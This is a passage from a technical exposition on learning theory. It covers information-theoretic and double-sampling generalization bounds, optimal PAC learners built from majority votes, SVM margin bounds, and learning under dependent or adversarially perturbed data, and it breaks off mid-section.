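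They also show that a learner with no training errors has an average true error of at most 3I/m. With 10,000 students, using two bits for I gives a bound of 0.04%, and using the logarithm of the number of patterns on the pool gives 0.30%. This learner's actual average error is about 0.01%.

An earlier approach measured how much information the output contains about the sample, without fixing the pool. That quantity is infinite for the seller, because a single value from a continuous distribution has infinitely many digits. Once the pool is known, each example carries only one bit of information, which is whether it was in S.

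Many thresholds share each pattern, so an ERM could encode the whole split in the later decimal places of its threshold. Its I would then be m·ln 2, although its predictions would be as good as before. Steinke and Zakynthinou therefore claim only that every class of VC dimension d has some ERM with I ≤ d·ln m + 2. They require this ERM to return the same hypothesis if we relabel the data to agree with its output, whether or not we also add more examples that agree.

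*Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms* (Harutyunyan, Raginsky and colleagues, 2021) avoids the problem by measuring only what the predictions on the pool reveal about the coins. These predictions take at most Π(2m) patterns, so the information is at most ln Π(2m) for every learner, including one that hides data in the decimals. For thresholds and 10,000 students, the average gap is therefore at most 4.5 points. The paper also tests a version of the bound that measures what one pair of predictions reveals about one coin. It stayed close to the actual gap even for a neural network with 3 million parameters, trained deterministically on 4,000 examples.

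Bounds become tighter when they use the information in less of the output. Wang and Mao (2023), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds from Supersamples*, use only the difference between the two losses in each pair. If the learner makes no training errors and each loss is 0 or 1, the information this difference gives about the coin can be calculated exactly. The difference is nonzero only when ĥ mislabels the ghost example, and its sign then reveals the coin. Otherwise it is zero, which is equally likely for either side of the coin and so reveals nothing. The average information per pair, in bits, therefore equals the average true error.

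Bounds based on information give weaker guarantees about rare failures than bounds based on counting. If a learner memorises its data with probability 1% and otherwise returns a fixed hypothesis, its I is about 1% of the maximum, but its chance of a very large gap is 1% however large m is. In general, Steinke and Zakynthinou bound the probability of a gap of ε or more by (3I + 2)/(ε²m), whereas a count N of returnable hypotheses gives a bound that falls exponentially with m, because it covers even the outputs that the learner rarely returns.

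### Different prices for different hypotheses

The union bound charges every hypothesis the same price, ln N. We can instead distribute the allowed failure probability δ unevenly. Let π be a probability distribution over the patterns on the pool, called a prior. We let pattern h fail with probability δ·π(h), and these probabilities add up to δ. By Hoeffding's inequality over the swaps, with probability at least 1 − δ every pattern satisfies

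err_S′(h) − err_S(h) ≤ √(2 ln(1/(δ·π(h)))/m).

Like the returnable set, the prior may depend on the pool but must not change when we swap the members of a pair. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, call such a prior swap-invariant.

For example, the teacher may expect the best threshold to be near last year's pass mark, and give half of the prior to the ten nearest patterns and the other half to the remaining 19,991. With m = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the allowed gap between the two halves of the double sample is 3.9 points for the ten favoured patterns and 5.5 points for the others. A uniform prior would allow 5.4 points for every pattern.

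In an infinite class of real-valued predictors, a single hypothesis may have prior probability zero. Li and Xu replace π(h) with the prior probability of the ball B(h, u), which contains all hypotheses whose losses on the pool are within distance u of those of h. They combine these probabilities over all scales, as in chaining. For losses between 0 and 1 and any swap-invariant prior, the gap between the halves is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

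α + (1/√m)·∫ √(ln(1/π(B(h, u)))) du + √(ln(ln(2m)/δ)/m),

where u runs from α to √2 and we can choose the best α for each h. A closely related theorem bounds the gap to the true error, with a prior fixed before the data arrive. Using all scales can matter a great deal. If ln(1/π(B(h, u))) is about k/u² for some number k, the integral gives a gap of order √(k/m), ignoring logarithms, while a single scale gives only (k/m)^(1/4).

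The purpose of this work is to explain why large neural networks generalise. A network passes its input through layers, each of which multiplies by a weight matrix and applies a simple nonlinear function. Up to constants, logarithms and some simplifications, the gap for a fully connected network is at most

√((1/m)·Σ_l (w_l + w_(l−1))·r_l),

where w_l is the width of layer l and r_l is roughly the number of directions in which the inputs to that layer vary appreciably. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs that uses ten directions, the term is 20,000, although the layer has a million weights. In the experiments, r_l fell during training, and the overall complexity decreased as the networks became larger. In a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, most layers ended up with an effective rank close to zero.

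Li and Xu's guarantee without extra conditions depends on how the features behave on the whole distribution D, which the learner doesn't know. Computing it from the training sample alone requires the sample to capture the important directions of the features, and it is an open problem when this holds. The integral can also be much larger than the largest gap. For any p up to a constant, some problems have a largest gap of order p but an integral of order √p.

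### A limit of the information approach

*An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (Yueksel, 2026) proves that, for some problems, every accurate learner reveals nearly every coin and still has a tiny gap. The learners are linear predictors with weight vectors of length at most 1, and the loss is smooth and convex, such as the logistic loss, with or without a penalty for large weights. The inputs are vectors of random signs, scaled to length 1, with at least about as many dimensions as there are examples. A learner counts as accurate if its average loss is within ε of the best possible on every distribution in a certain family. The theorem applies when m is of the smallest order that allows this accuracy.

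Under these conditions, every accurate learner has a distribution in the family for which the loss differences reveal on the order of m bits. Wang and Mao's bound then stays above a positive constant, however large m is. The true gap, however, is at most 4L/√m, where L is the steepest slope of the loss. The proof uses random signs and the contraction inequality.

The simplest example is a learner that returns the average of its training inputs. Each training example has weight 1/m in the average, so its loss is about 1/m lower than its ghost partner's. The other examples add noise of order 1/√(md) to this difference, where d is now the number of dimensions. If d is at least of order m, the noise is no larger than the 1/m effect, so the sign of the difference usually reveals the coin. A loss difference of 1/m hardly affects the gap, but it can reveal as much about the coin as a difference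 of 1. In Wang and Mao's exact formula, every nonzero difference has size 1, so this mismatch does not arise.

Yueksel also measured the information for this learner and for a logistic one, with 50 to 3,000 examples and 64 times as many dimensions as examples. The loss differences carried about 0.9 bits per pair in every run. For the averaging learner, the information bound stayed at about 2.1 while the gap shrank like 1/m, so the bound was 128 to 6,290 times the gap. With 3,000 examples, the bound from random signs was 0.07 and the gap was 0.0003.

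The bound fails because it multiplies the information by the largest possible loss difference. If we multiply by the typical size instead, it becomes

(1/m)·Σ√(2·E[X_i²]·I_i),

where X_i is the loss difference of pair i and I_i is the information it gives about its coin, in nats. This has the right order, but the information contributes little to it. The root-mean-square loss difference is itself an upper bound on the gap, and in the measurements for the averaging learner it was only 12–13% too high.

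## How loose the guarantee is, and the logarithm it leaves behind

For threshold rules in the realisable case, we can calculate exactly how many examples the teacher needs. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the sample must contain a grade from the interval of probability 0.1 on each side of the pass mark, as in the ε-net example. The probability that m students miss at least one of these intervals is 2 · 0.9^m − 0.8^m, which falls below 5% at m = 35. The simpler bound 2e^(−εm) gives 37. The double sampling bound, 2(2m + 1)2^(−εm/2), gives 291, about eight times the exact number.

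### What each step costs

Thresholds are simple enough that we can also calculate the probability of the event C from the ghost sample lemma. Write k for εm/2, the number of ghost errors that the lemma requires. A threshold above the pass mark is wrong about the students in between, so C happens on that side only if the k pooled grades nearest to the pass mark all belong to the ghost half. This has probability at most 2^(−k), and the same holds on the other side. Starting from the direct argument, we can now add the steps of the proof one at a time:

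| Step added | Bound on the probability of failure | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct argument | 2e^(−εm) | 37 |
| Errors on a ghost sample instead of true error | 2 · 2^(−εm/2) | 107 |
| Factor 2 from the ghost sample lemma | 4 · 2^(−εm/2) | 127 |
| Union bound, each pattern with its own probability | 8 · 2^(−εm/2) | 147 |
| Union bound, same probability for every pattern | 2(2m + 1)2^(−εm/2) | 291 |
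| General bound (2em/d)^d on the number of patterns | 4em · 2^(−εm/2) | 322 |
| Closed formula of Blumer and colleagues | – | 562 |

The first large loss is the weaker exponent from the comparison with compression, about 0.35εm instead of εm. It arises because the lemma requires only half the expected number of errors, and each falls in the ghost half with probability one half.

The union bound by itself loosens the guarantee only slightly. For every j there are only two thresholds with j errors on the pool, one on each side of the pass mark, and each has all its errors in the ghost half with probability at most 2^(−j). Summing 2 · 2^(−j) over all j ≥ k gives 4 · 2^(−k), twice the bound for C itself. More of the looseness comes from using 2^(−k) for all 2m + 1 patterns, including those with 50 or 100 errors. For thresholds, this step is also the only source of the logarithm of 1/ε in the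 sample size.

### Tighter constants

Shawe-Taylor, Anthony and Biggs (1989), in *Bounding Sample Size with the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, reduced the loss in the exponent with the method that Komlós and colleagues later used for ε-nets, a larger ghost sample that must contain more of the expected errors. With roughly εm²/d ghost examples and a required fraction close to 1 instead of 1/2, the factor 2^(−εm/2) becomes almost e^(−εm). The bound on the number of patterns rises from (2em/d)^d to about (eεm²/d²)^d, which costs much less. The paper's formula,

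(2d·ln(6/ε) + ln(2/δ))/(ε(1 − √ε)),

gives 1,252 examples for the earlier case with d = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, compared with 5,618 from the formula of Blumer and colleagues. It requires d to be at least 2, so it does not cover thresholds.

Leboeuf and colleagues combine a ghost sample of any size with the version of the lemma that keeps the whole gap and with exact hypergeometric probabilities. If we solve each bound numerically for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, using the same bound on the growth function, we get these sample sizes for consistent hypotheses:

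| Bound | d = 10 | d = 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Original double sampling bound | 2,144 | 7,195 |
| Shawe-Taylor and colleagues | 1,022 | 3,276 |
| Leboeuf and colleagues, ghost sample of size m | about 915 | about 3,050 |
| Leboeuf and colleagues, best ghost sample | about 790 | about 2,640 |

The best ghost sample in the last row is about four times the size of the training sample. The paper's rule of thumb is the same for training errors of around 5%, but for higher training errors the best size can be almost 100m. The teacher has to choose the size before seeing the number of training errors, because the proof uses one ghost sample for all hypotheses. Across 880 combinations of sample size, training error, d and δ, the best size gave a bound that was on average 8.5% smaller than the bound from a ghost sample of size m, and 10.3% smaller for hypotheses without training errors.

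For d = 50 and 2,000 examples, a consistent hypothesis has a true error of at most 16.5% by this bound. Vapnik's uniform bound gives 37.0%, his relative bound 54.7%, and a 2004 bound by Olivier Catoni 30.0%. Bounds from chaining have no logarithm in the agnostic case, but Leboeuf and colleagues calculate that the one they tested is tighter than Vapnik's uniform bound only when the number of examples exceeds roughly 10^335 times d.

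### How many examples every learner needs

The improved bounds still contain the term d·ln(m/d), so the sample size still grows like (d/ε)ln(1/ε). We need a lower bound to tell whether this growth is necessary. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues proved in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* that for ε up to 1/8 and δ up to 1/100, every learner needs at least (d − 1)/(32ε) examples, even if it has unlimited computing power and may return hypotheses outside H.

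1. Take d points that H shatters. Give one of them probability 1 − 8ε and divide the remaining 8ε equally among the other d − 1 rare points. Choose the correct labels of the rare points by coin flips. Since H shatters the points, some hypothesis in H matches whatever comes up.
2. With (d − 1)/(32ε) examples, an average of (d − 1)/4 land on rare points. With probability at least 8%, the learner sees no more than half of the rare points.
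3. When that happens, the learner can only guess the labels of the unseen points, and it gets at least a quarter of all the rare points wrong on average. Its average error is therefore at least 2ε.
4. The error can never exceed 8ε, so an average of 2ε means that it is above ε with probability greater than 1/7. The learner therefore fails with a probability of at least 0.08/7, which is more than 1%.

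Blumer and colleagues had already shown that a learner needs at least ((1 − ε)/ε)ln(1/δ) examples. Their argument uses two hypotheses that agree on one point and disagree on another with a probability just above ε. A learner that never sees the second point cannot know its label, and this happens with probability about (1 − ε)^m. Together, the two results give a lower bound of order

(d + ln(1/δ))/ε.

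The constants here are loose too. For d = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the first result requires 3 examples and the second requires 42.

### A class in which the logarithm is real

The upper bound for ERM exceeds this lower bound by a factor of ln(1/ε). For thresholds, we saw that the extra factor comes from the proof, but in other classes some ERMs need the extra samples.

Suppose the inputs fall into 110 groups and H contains every hypothesis that labels exactly ten groups 1 and the rest 0. The VC dimension of H is 10. The target labels ten particular groups 1, and D spreads its probability evenly over the other 100, so the learner sees only the label 0. A consistent hypothesis can assign 1 to any ten groups missing from the sample, and its true error is 1% for each of those ten that has positive probability under D.

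An ERM that prefers groups that occur under the distribution has 10% error as long as at least ten of the 100 groups are missing from the sample. After about 230 examples, ten are still missing on average, and it takes about 280 to bring the number below ten with probability 95%. In general, with d/ε groups that occur under the distribution, it takes about (d/ε)ln(1/ε) examples until fewer than d are missing. So no proof can remove the logarithm from a guarantee that covers every consistent hypothesis.

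Unlike the thresholds, this class has many hypotheses with an error close to ε. It has C(100, 10), or about 1.7 · 10^13, hypotheses with a true error of exactly 10%. Each is consistent with the sample with probability 0.9^m, so a plain union bound over them requires 318 examples, not many more than the 280 that are necessary.

Choosing more cleverly among the consistent hypotheses doesn't help much either. Suppose ten of the groups that occur are missing from the sample. The learner then has 20 unseen groups and can't tell which ten never occur. If we pick the target at random, the learner gives the label 1 to five occurring groups on average, which is an error of 5%. A proper learner must return a hypothesis from H, and Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Majority-of-Three*, point out that no proper learner achieves the optimal rate in general. In this example, a learner that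 may return any rule can label everything 0 and make no errors.

### Voting among ERMs

The usual way to get a predictor outside H is to take a majority vote of hypotheses in H. Aden-Ali and colleagues study the simplest version, which splits the training sample into three equal parts, runs the same ERM on each, and combines the three resulting hypotheses by majority vote. The vote is wrong on an input only if at least two of the three hypotheses are, so it is enough to bound how often two ERMs trained on separate samples make the same mistake.

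Let p_x be the probability that an ERM trained on n random examples mislabels the input x. The average error of one ERM is the average of p_x over D, and the probability that two independent ERMs are both wrong is the average of p_x². The proof groups the inputs by p_x:

1. Let region i contain the inputs with p_x between 2^(−i) and 2^(−i+1). If the region has probability P_i, about n_i = P_i·n training examples fall in it.
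2. The hypothesis is consistent with those examples. By the theorem for consistent hypotheses, applied only to inputs in the region, its average error there is at most of order (d/n_i)ln(n_i/d). This step uses double sampling.
3. But the average error in region i is at least 2^(−i), by the definition of the region. So n_i can be at most of order d·i·2^i.
4. The region therefore adds at most P_i · 4 · 4^(−i) to the probability of a joint error, which is of order (d/n)·i·2^(−i). These terms add up to a constant times d/n.

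For a single ERM, step 4 would contain 2^(−i) instead of 4^(−i). Each region could then add a term of order i·d/n, and the sum would no longer converge.

We can see the effect in the previous example with 10,000 occurring groups instead of 100. Suppose the ERM goes through the occurring groups in a fixed order and labels the first ten unseen groups 1. With 60,000 examples, about 25 groups are missing from the sample, so a single ERM has an error of 0.10%. A majority vote of three ERMs, each trained on 20,000 examples, has an average error of about 0.03%. But with only 100 occurring groups and 300 examples, the vote is worse, with an error of about 7% compared with 5% for the single ERM. Splitting the data loses a constant factor, which at that size outweighs the gain from removing the logarithm.

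This result concerns the average error. For a guarantee with probability 1 − δ, the bound proved by Aden-Ali and colleagues has an extra factor of order ln ln(n/d) in the term with d, which they conjecture is unnecessary. It matters that the three parts are separate. Hans Simon had earlier proposed training the three ERMs on the first third, the first two thirds and the whole sample, which gives two of them more data. Aden-Ali and colleagues prove that, for some classes and ERMs, the vote among Simon's three ERMs loses a factor of ln ln(n/d).

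*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) applies the result to mistakes shared between models. If several banks use models trained on the same data, they may all wrongly reject the same applicant. Training two ERMs on separate halves of the data gives an average probability of a shared mistake of order d/n, whereas a single ERM trained on all the data can be wrong with a probability of order (d/n)ln(n/d).

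### Removing the logarithm completely

*The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) built on Simon's idea to give the first learner that provably needs only on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples. This settled a question that Ehrenfeucht and colleagues had listed as open. The learner divides the sample into quarters S_0, S_1, S_2 and S_3 and calls itself three times on S_0. Each call adds two of the other three quarters to every training set it produces. The recursion stops when S_0 has at most three examples. The learner then runs ERM on each training set and predicts by majority vote over the resulting hypotheses. From 4^10 examples (about a million), it makes 3^10 = 59,049 overlapping training sets.

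Let h_1 be the majority vote from the call that did not receive S_1. It is independent of S_1, so the examples of S_1 that h_1 mislabels are a random sample from its error region. There are about N = err(h_1)·m/4 of them. Every hypothesis g from the other two calls is consistent with S_1, and therefore with these N examples. The double sampling theorem, applied within the error region, bounds the error of g there by about

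(2/N)(d·log₂(2eN/d) + log₂(2/δ)).

To get the probability that h_1 and g are both wrong, we multiply this by err(h_1), which cancels the err(h_1) in N and leaves a factor of order 1/m. The logarithm now contains N/d instead of m/d. By induction, err(h_1) is of order d/m, ignoring the term with δ, so N is a constant times d and log(N/d) is a constant. Whenever the full vote is wrong about an input, both classifiers in a randomly chosen pair of this kind are wrong about it with probability at least 1/12, so the error of the vote is at most 12 times the bound for a pair.

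Double sampling is thus still an essential part of the proof, but on a sample small enough for the logarithm not to matter. The price is a large constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

(1800/(m + 1))(d + ln(18/δ)).

For d = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the guarantee for the vote requires about 286,000 examples, compared with about 790 for the best double sampling bound. It is better than the original double sampling bound for a single ERM only above about 10^430 examples. These comparisons are between upper bounds, so they do not show that the vote performs badly on smaller samples.

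Kasper Green Larsen later proved that bagging, a common practical method, is also optimal. Each ERM trains on examples drawn at random with replacement from S, instead of on sets with carefully arranged overlaps, and on the order of ln(m/δ) such training sets are enough. Aden-Ali and colleagues note that the proof is even more involved than Hanneke's and is based on his analysis.

The one-inclusion graph algorithm of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth avoids double sampling. It predicts the label of one new point from the patterns of H on all m + 1 points. Its average error is at most d/(m + 1), by the kind of symmetry argument that Chervonenkis used for one held-out point in 1966. The guarantee for individual samples is much weaker. For some classes and some versions of the algorithm, the error is of order d/(δm) with probability δ, which is no better than Markov's inequality gives. Aden-Ali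 and colleagues report that a vote among many such predictors, trained on the first m/2, m/2 + 1 and so on up to m examples, restores the optimal rate.

### When the best hypothesis makes errors

In the agnostic case, chaining gave an excess error of order √((d + ln(1/δ))/m) for ERM. If we look only at the worst distribution, no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, show that the logarithm reappears if we also take into account τ, the true error of the best hypothesis h*. The excess error of ERM is then at most of order

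√(τ(d·ln(1/τ) + ln(1/δ))/m) + (d·ln(m/d) + ln(1/δ))/m,

while the lower bound for all learners is the same expression without ln(1/τ) and ln(m/d). They prove that every proper learner loses the factor √(ln(1/τ)) for some classes, provided that τ is not extremely small. The factor is about 1.5 for τ = 10% and 2.6 for τ = 0.1%. Their proof uses a class like the one with 110 groups, in which every hypothesis must give the wrong label to exactly d of about d/τ points.

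They also give an improper learner that avoids this factor. If all the nearly optimal hypotheses in H agree on almost every input, their training errors rise and fall together, and ERM is already accurate enough. Otherwise the learner finds two nearly optimal hypotheses that often disagree. Suppose both have an error of 10% and they disagree on 4% of inputs. Exactly one is wrong on each of those inputs, so both are wrong on 8% of all inputs, and their error on the 96% where they agree is only 8.3%. The learner repeats this on the inputs where they agree until the best error there is small, and then runs ERM separately on that part and on the inputs where some pair disagrees.

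The excess error is at most of order

√(τ(d + ln(1/δ))/m) + ln⁵(m/d)(d + ln(1/δ))/m.

Because of the fifth power, the second term is smaller than the first only for very large samples. For τ = 10%, ignoring constants and δ, m must be more than about 10^17 times d.

### Averaging over all ghost samples

The ghost sample lemma loses a factor of 2 and half of the expected errors because it replaces the true error with an estimate. Hanneke and Kontorovich (2026), in *Sharp margin-based generalization bounds for realizable SVM*, use an exact identity instead. Draw m + ℓ examples, train on m of them and test on the other ℓ. For a fixed training sample, the probability that the hypothesis mislabels all ℓ test examples is err(ĥ)^ℓ. Every set of ℓ positions is equally likely to be the test set, so

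E[err(ĥ)^ℓ] = E[number of sets B]/C(m + ℓ, ℓ),

where we count the sets B of ℓ examples that the learner gets entirely wrong when it trains on the rest. For ℓ = 1, this is again the argument with one held-out point.

The teacher's thresholds show how much this can improve the bound. Suppose the learner returns the lowest passing grade in its sample. It mislabels every student in B only if B consists of the ℓ students with the lowest passing grades in the pool, so there is at most one such set. By Markov's inequality, the true error is above ε with probability at most 1/(C(m + ℓ, ℓ)·ε^ℓ). For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, taking ℓ = 4 shows that 45 examples are enough. The double sampling bound requires 291, and this learner actually needs 29.

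Hanneke and Kontorovich apply the identity to the support vector machine (SVM), the method that separates two classes by the hyperplane with the largest margin. They consider hyperplanes through the origin. Let γ be the distance from the hyperplane to the nearest training input and r the length of the longest training input. With probability at least 1 − δ, if the hyperplane separates the training sample, its true error is at most

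(648/m)(r²/γ² + ln(1/δ)).

This bound contains neither the number of dimensions nor a logarithm of m. The proof requires counting the sets B for which the SVM trained on the other examples is wrong on every example in B. There are at most e^(8k + 2ℓ) such sets with r²/γ² at most k, however large the pool is. Setting ℓ to about 8k + ln(1/δ) and applying Markov's inequality to err^ℓ then gives an error of order ℓ/m.

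To count the sets B, we scale the inputs to length at most 1 and describe each hyperplane by the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. An example that the SVM mislabels has a score of at most 0. If one set contains an example and another doesn't, their weight vectors give that example scores that differ by at least 1, so the vectors cannot be close together. But all of them have a squared length of at most k. Suppose we pick one of the sets at random and reveal, one example at a time, whether it belongs to the set. We can choose the examples so that the answers carry at most 8 nats for each unit by which they reduce the spread of the remaining weight vectors, plus 2 nats for each member of B. The spread starts at no more than k, so the answers carry at most 8k + 2ℓ nats in total, and there are at most e^(8k + 2ℓ) sets.

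Inputs longer than r need a separate argument, because they could fall far on the wrong side of the hyperplane. Their total probability is at most of order ln(1/δ)/m, since r is the largest of m independent lengths. The proof uses neither sample compression nor a bound on the number of support vectors.

The bound from random signs in the previous section also applies to margins, but it falls only like 1/√m. For r/γ = 5 and δ = 0.05, it guarantees an error of at most 10% with about 12,600 examples, provided we know in advance that r/γ is at most 5. The new bound requires about 181,000. For errors ε below about 0.7%, the new bound requires fewer examples, and its advantage grows in proportion to 1/ε.

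### Networks that fit random labels

A large neural network can often fit its training sample perfectly even if we replace the labels with coin flips. The network's hypothesis class then produces all 2^m patterns on S, and at least as many on the pool. The bound 2Π(2m)2^(−εm/2) is therefore at least 2 · 2^(m/2) for every ε up to 1, so it gives no guarantee.

Counting the patterns in the class more carefully cannot change this. After training on coin flips, the network makes no training errors but has a true error of about one half. A bound that depends only on the class and holds for every distribution must allow for this case, so it cannot guarantee an error below one half on real labels, even if the network predicts them well. Leboeuf and colleagues recommend their bound for models with modest VC dimension, such as decision trees and rule lists, and accept that it is not the right measure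 for such networks. Useful bounds for networks must depend on the data or on the hypothesis that training finds, as those with swap-invariant priors do.

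## Assumptions behind each step and what happens when they fail

The guarantees so far hold for every distribution D, but only if the examples are independent, the class produces few patterns of errors on the pool, and the bad event has a well-defined probability. Each of these conditions can fail for a class of VC dimension 1 or less.

### Examples that depend on earlier examples

The examples do not all have to come from the same distribution. Suppose each student comes from a different school, so the i-th student has distribution D_i. If we draw the i-th ghost student from D_i too, we can still swap the two, and the bound 4Π(2m)e^(−ε²m/8) still holds, where the true error is now the average error over D_1, …, D_m. Only the proof by permutations fails, because it can move a student to a position with a different distribution.

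Dependence between examples is a more serious problem. Suppose each exam result is a coin flip, and an admissions office picks each new student after seeing the earlier results. The first student has a grade of 50, and each later student's grade is halfway between the highest failing grade and the lowest passing grade so far, using 0 if nobody has failed and 100 if nobody has passed. Every threshold has a 50% chance of being wrong about the next student. But some threshold is right about all the students so far, because each result only narrows the range of thresholds that fit. The gap between training and true error therefore stays at 50 percentage points however many students there are, whereas the earlier bound for 10,000 independent students was 5.6 points.

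Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities*, describe a version of symmetrisation that allows for such dependence. It draws the ghost examples one at a time:

1. At step t, draw the ghost example Z′_t from the same distribution as the real example Z_t, given the real examples before it. Given this past, we can swap Z_t and Z′_t.
2. A swap changes the past of every later example. If the first student passed and the first ghost student failed, swapping them changes the second student's grade from 25 to 75. So we replace each later distribution with the worst possible one, whatever happened before. The swap then only changes the sign of one difference between losses.
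3. The worst example at step t may depend on the earlier signs σ_1, …, σ_(t−1). The examples therefore form a binary tree, in which each sign decides whether we go left or right.

The true error becomes the average, over the T steps, of a hypothesis's expected error given the past. On average, the largest gap between this and the training error is at most 2R, where

R = the largest value, over all trees z, of E[sup_h (1/T)Σσ_t·e(h, z_t)].

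Here e(h, z_t) is 1 if h mislabels the example z_t and 0 otherwise. If all the nodes on each level of the tree hold the same example, this is the ordinary Rademacher average for a fixed sample. For thresholds, the admissions office's grades form a tree with 50 at the top, 25 and 75 below it, and so on. For any sequence of signs, some threshold matches them all, so 2R is 1 for every T and the bound correctly gives no guarantee.

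### The condition that replaces finite VC dimension

The Littlestone dimension of a class is the depth of the deepest complete binary tree of inputs such that, for every path, some hypothesis labels each input 0 where the path turns left and 1 where it turns right. It is at least the VC dimension, because a shattered set gives such a tree when each level uses one of its points at every node. Thresholds on the real numbers have VC dimension 1 and infinite Littlestone dimension.

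The largest gap tends to 0 for every dependent process if and only if R tends to 0. For classes with two labels, this happens exactly when the Littlestone dimension is finite. Rakhlin and colleagues also give a tree version of the Sauer–Shelah lemma. It uses a list of labelled trees of depth T such that, for every hypothesis and every path, some tree on the list agrees with the hypothesis along that path. This list can be much shorter than a list of every way the class can label all 2^T − 1 nodes. If the Littlestone dimension is d, there is such a list with at most C(T,0) + … + C(T,d) members. With a list of N members, the average gap is at most √(2 ln N/T), as in Massart's lemma.

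Rounding the grades makes thresholds learnable even when an adversary picks the students. Grades from 0 to 100 with one decimal place take 1,001 values, so thresholds can label them in only 1,002 ways and have a Littlestone dimension of 9. With 10,000 students, the average gap is at most √(2 ln 1002/10000), or 3.7 percentage points. Smoothing the rules also works. If the prediction rises gradually from 0 to 1 over, say, five points, the class is learnable in this setting with the absolute difference as the loss, because an adversary can no longer exploit ever smaller differences between grades.

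### Between independence and an adversary

The worst-case tree gives too pessimistic a bound when the dependence between examples is limited. For stationary time series, *Rademacher complexity of stationary sequences* (2011) uses the same construction with a probability distribution over trees. *Online Learning* (2011) defines a complexity measure that depends on which distributions are possible at each step. The cases it covers range from independent examples to an unrestricted adversary.

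Learning is almost as easy as with independent data if the admissions office can choose the distribution of the next grade, but its density can never be more than ten times that of the uniform distribution on 0 to 100. The office can then no longer aim at ever smaller intervals. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (2022) bounds the sequential complexity for such data by the classical complexity, using a coupling, a construction that generates these data and independent data together.

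For the teacher, we draw 132 independent uniform grades at each step and accept each with a probability proportional to the density that the office chose. The first accepted grade has the right distribution, and the chance that we accept none is at most 0.9^132. With a probability above 99%, all 10,000 students' grades therefore belong to a pool of 1.32 million independent grades, on which thresholds have 1,320,001 patterns. The signs are independent of this pool, so the average gap is at most √(2 ln 1320001/10000), or 5.3 points, plus 1 point for the cases where the construction fails. The total is 6.3 points, compared with 4.3 points for independent students.

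### An adversary who reacts to the split or to the learner

A random split has the same weakness if the person who supplies the examples can see each choice as it is made. Suppose a school receives forms one at a time and keeps each for its sample with probability 10%. An adversary who supplies the forms and sees these choices makes the next grade slightly higher after a kept form and slightly lower after a discarded one, always staying between the kept and the discarded grades so far. Every kept form then has a lower grade than every discarded one, so some threshold has none of the sample above it but about 90% of all the forms.

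*Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (2021) proves that a random sample still represents the whole stream for all hypotheses in a class at once if and only if the class has finite Littlestone dimension. According to *The unstable formula theorem revisited via algorithms* (2022), the best possible accuracy is then the same function of dimension and δ as in the classical theorem, with the Littlestone dimension in place of the VC dimension.

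The examples may also depend on the learner's choices. In online learning, the learner picks a hypothesis in each round, and an adversary who knows the earlier choices then picks an example. The learner's regret is its number of errors minus that of the best single hypothesis in hindsight. Rakhlin and colleagues show that some learner has an average regret per round of at most 2R. Their proof does not construct this learner. It uses the minimax theorem from game theory to reverse the order of play, so that the learner can respond to the adversary's distribution.

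*On Learnability under General Stochastic Processes* (2020) points out that an ERM may not be that learner. For example, suppose there are infinitely many student ID numbers and each hypothesis labels exactly one of them 1. The adversary can always present the ID that the current ERM hypothesis labels 1 and reveal that its label is 0, so the ERM is wrong in every round. A learner that predicts 0 until it sees a 1 makes at most one error, and the Littlestone dimension of the class is 1.

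### Losses that check every small perturbation

We again assume independent examples. For ordinary errors, a class produces as many error patterns as label patterns, but the two counts can differ for other losses. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019), Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro study predictions that must withstand small changes to the input. Each input x has a set U(x) of possible perturbations, and a hypothesis makes a robust error on x if it mislabels any point in U(x).

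Suppose the students with grades 52, 61 and 78 all passed, and U(x) contains all grades within half a point of x. For each of the eight subsets of these students, the class has a hypothesis that predicts a pass everywhere except at one isolated grade close to each student's grade in the subset. For example, the hypothesis for the students with 52 and 78 might predict a fail only at 52.1 and 78.1. No two hypotheses predict a fail at the same grade.

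This class has VC dimension 1. If two isolated grades belong to the same hypothesis, no hypothesis labels only one of them 0. If they belong to different hypotheses, none labels both 0. But the hypotheses produce all eight patterns of robust errors on the three students. The same construction works for any number of students, so no function of the VC dimension can bound the number of patterns.

The failure affects learning as well as the proof. Suppose 3m students all pass, and keep only the hypotheses that make robust errors on exactly m of them. Pick one of these hypotheses at random as the target, and let D be uniform on the 2m students for which it is robust. After m examples, the learner has seen at most half of these 2m students. It must return a hypothesis with m robust errors. Even if all these errors are on students it hasn't seen, each falls among the 2m students with probability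 at least 1/2. The learner's average robust error is therefore at least (m/2)/(2m) = 1/4. Since the error can't exceed 1, it is above 1/8 with probability at least (1/4 − 1/8)/(1 − 1/8) = 1/7.

The lemma by Montasser and colleagues uses these constants. By combining such classes for every m, they obtain a single class of VC dimension 1 for which no proper learner ever succeeds, even though some hypothesis has no robust errors. In the example with 3m students, a learner allowed to choose a hypothesis outside the class could predict a pass for everyone.

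### Two ways to repair the count

If every perturbation set U(x) has at most k members, the double sampling argument still works. The labels at the 2mk perturbed points determine all the robust errors on the pool, so there are at most Π(2mk) error patterns. The sample size therefore grows only logarithmically with k. For VC dimension 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, allowing 100 perturbations of each input raises the sample size for consistent hypotheses from 2,144 to 3,625. Montasser and colleagues proved a similar dependence on k for a learner that can output hypotheses outside the class, and asked whether a proper learner could achieve it. The counting argument above shows that robust ERM, a proper learner that minimises robust training error, achieves it.

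For infinite perturbation sets, they show that every class of finite VC dimension d has an improper learner. In the realisable case, it works as follows:

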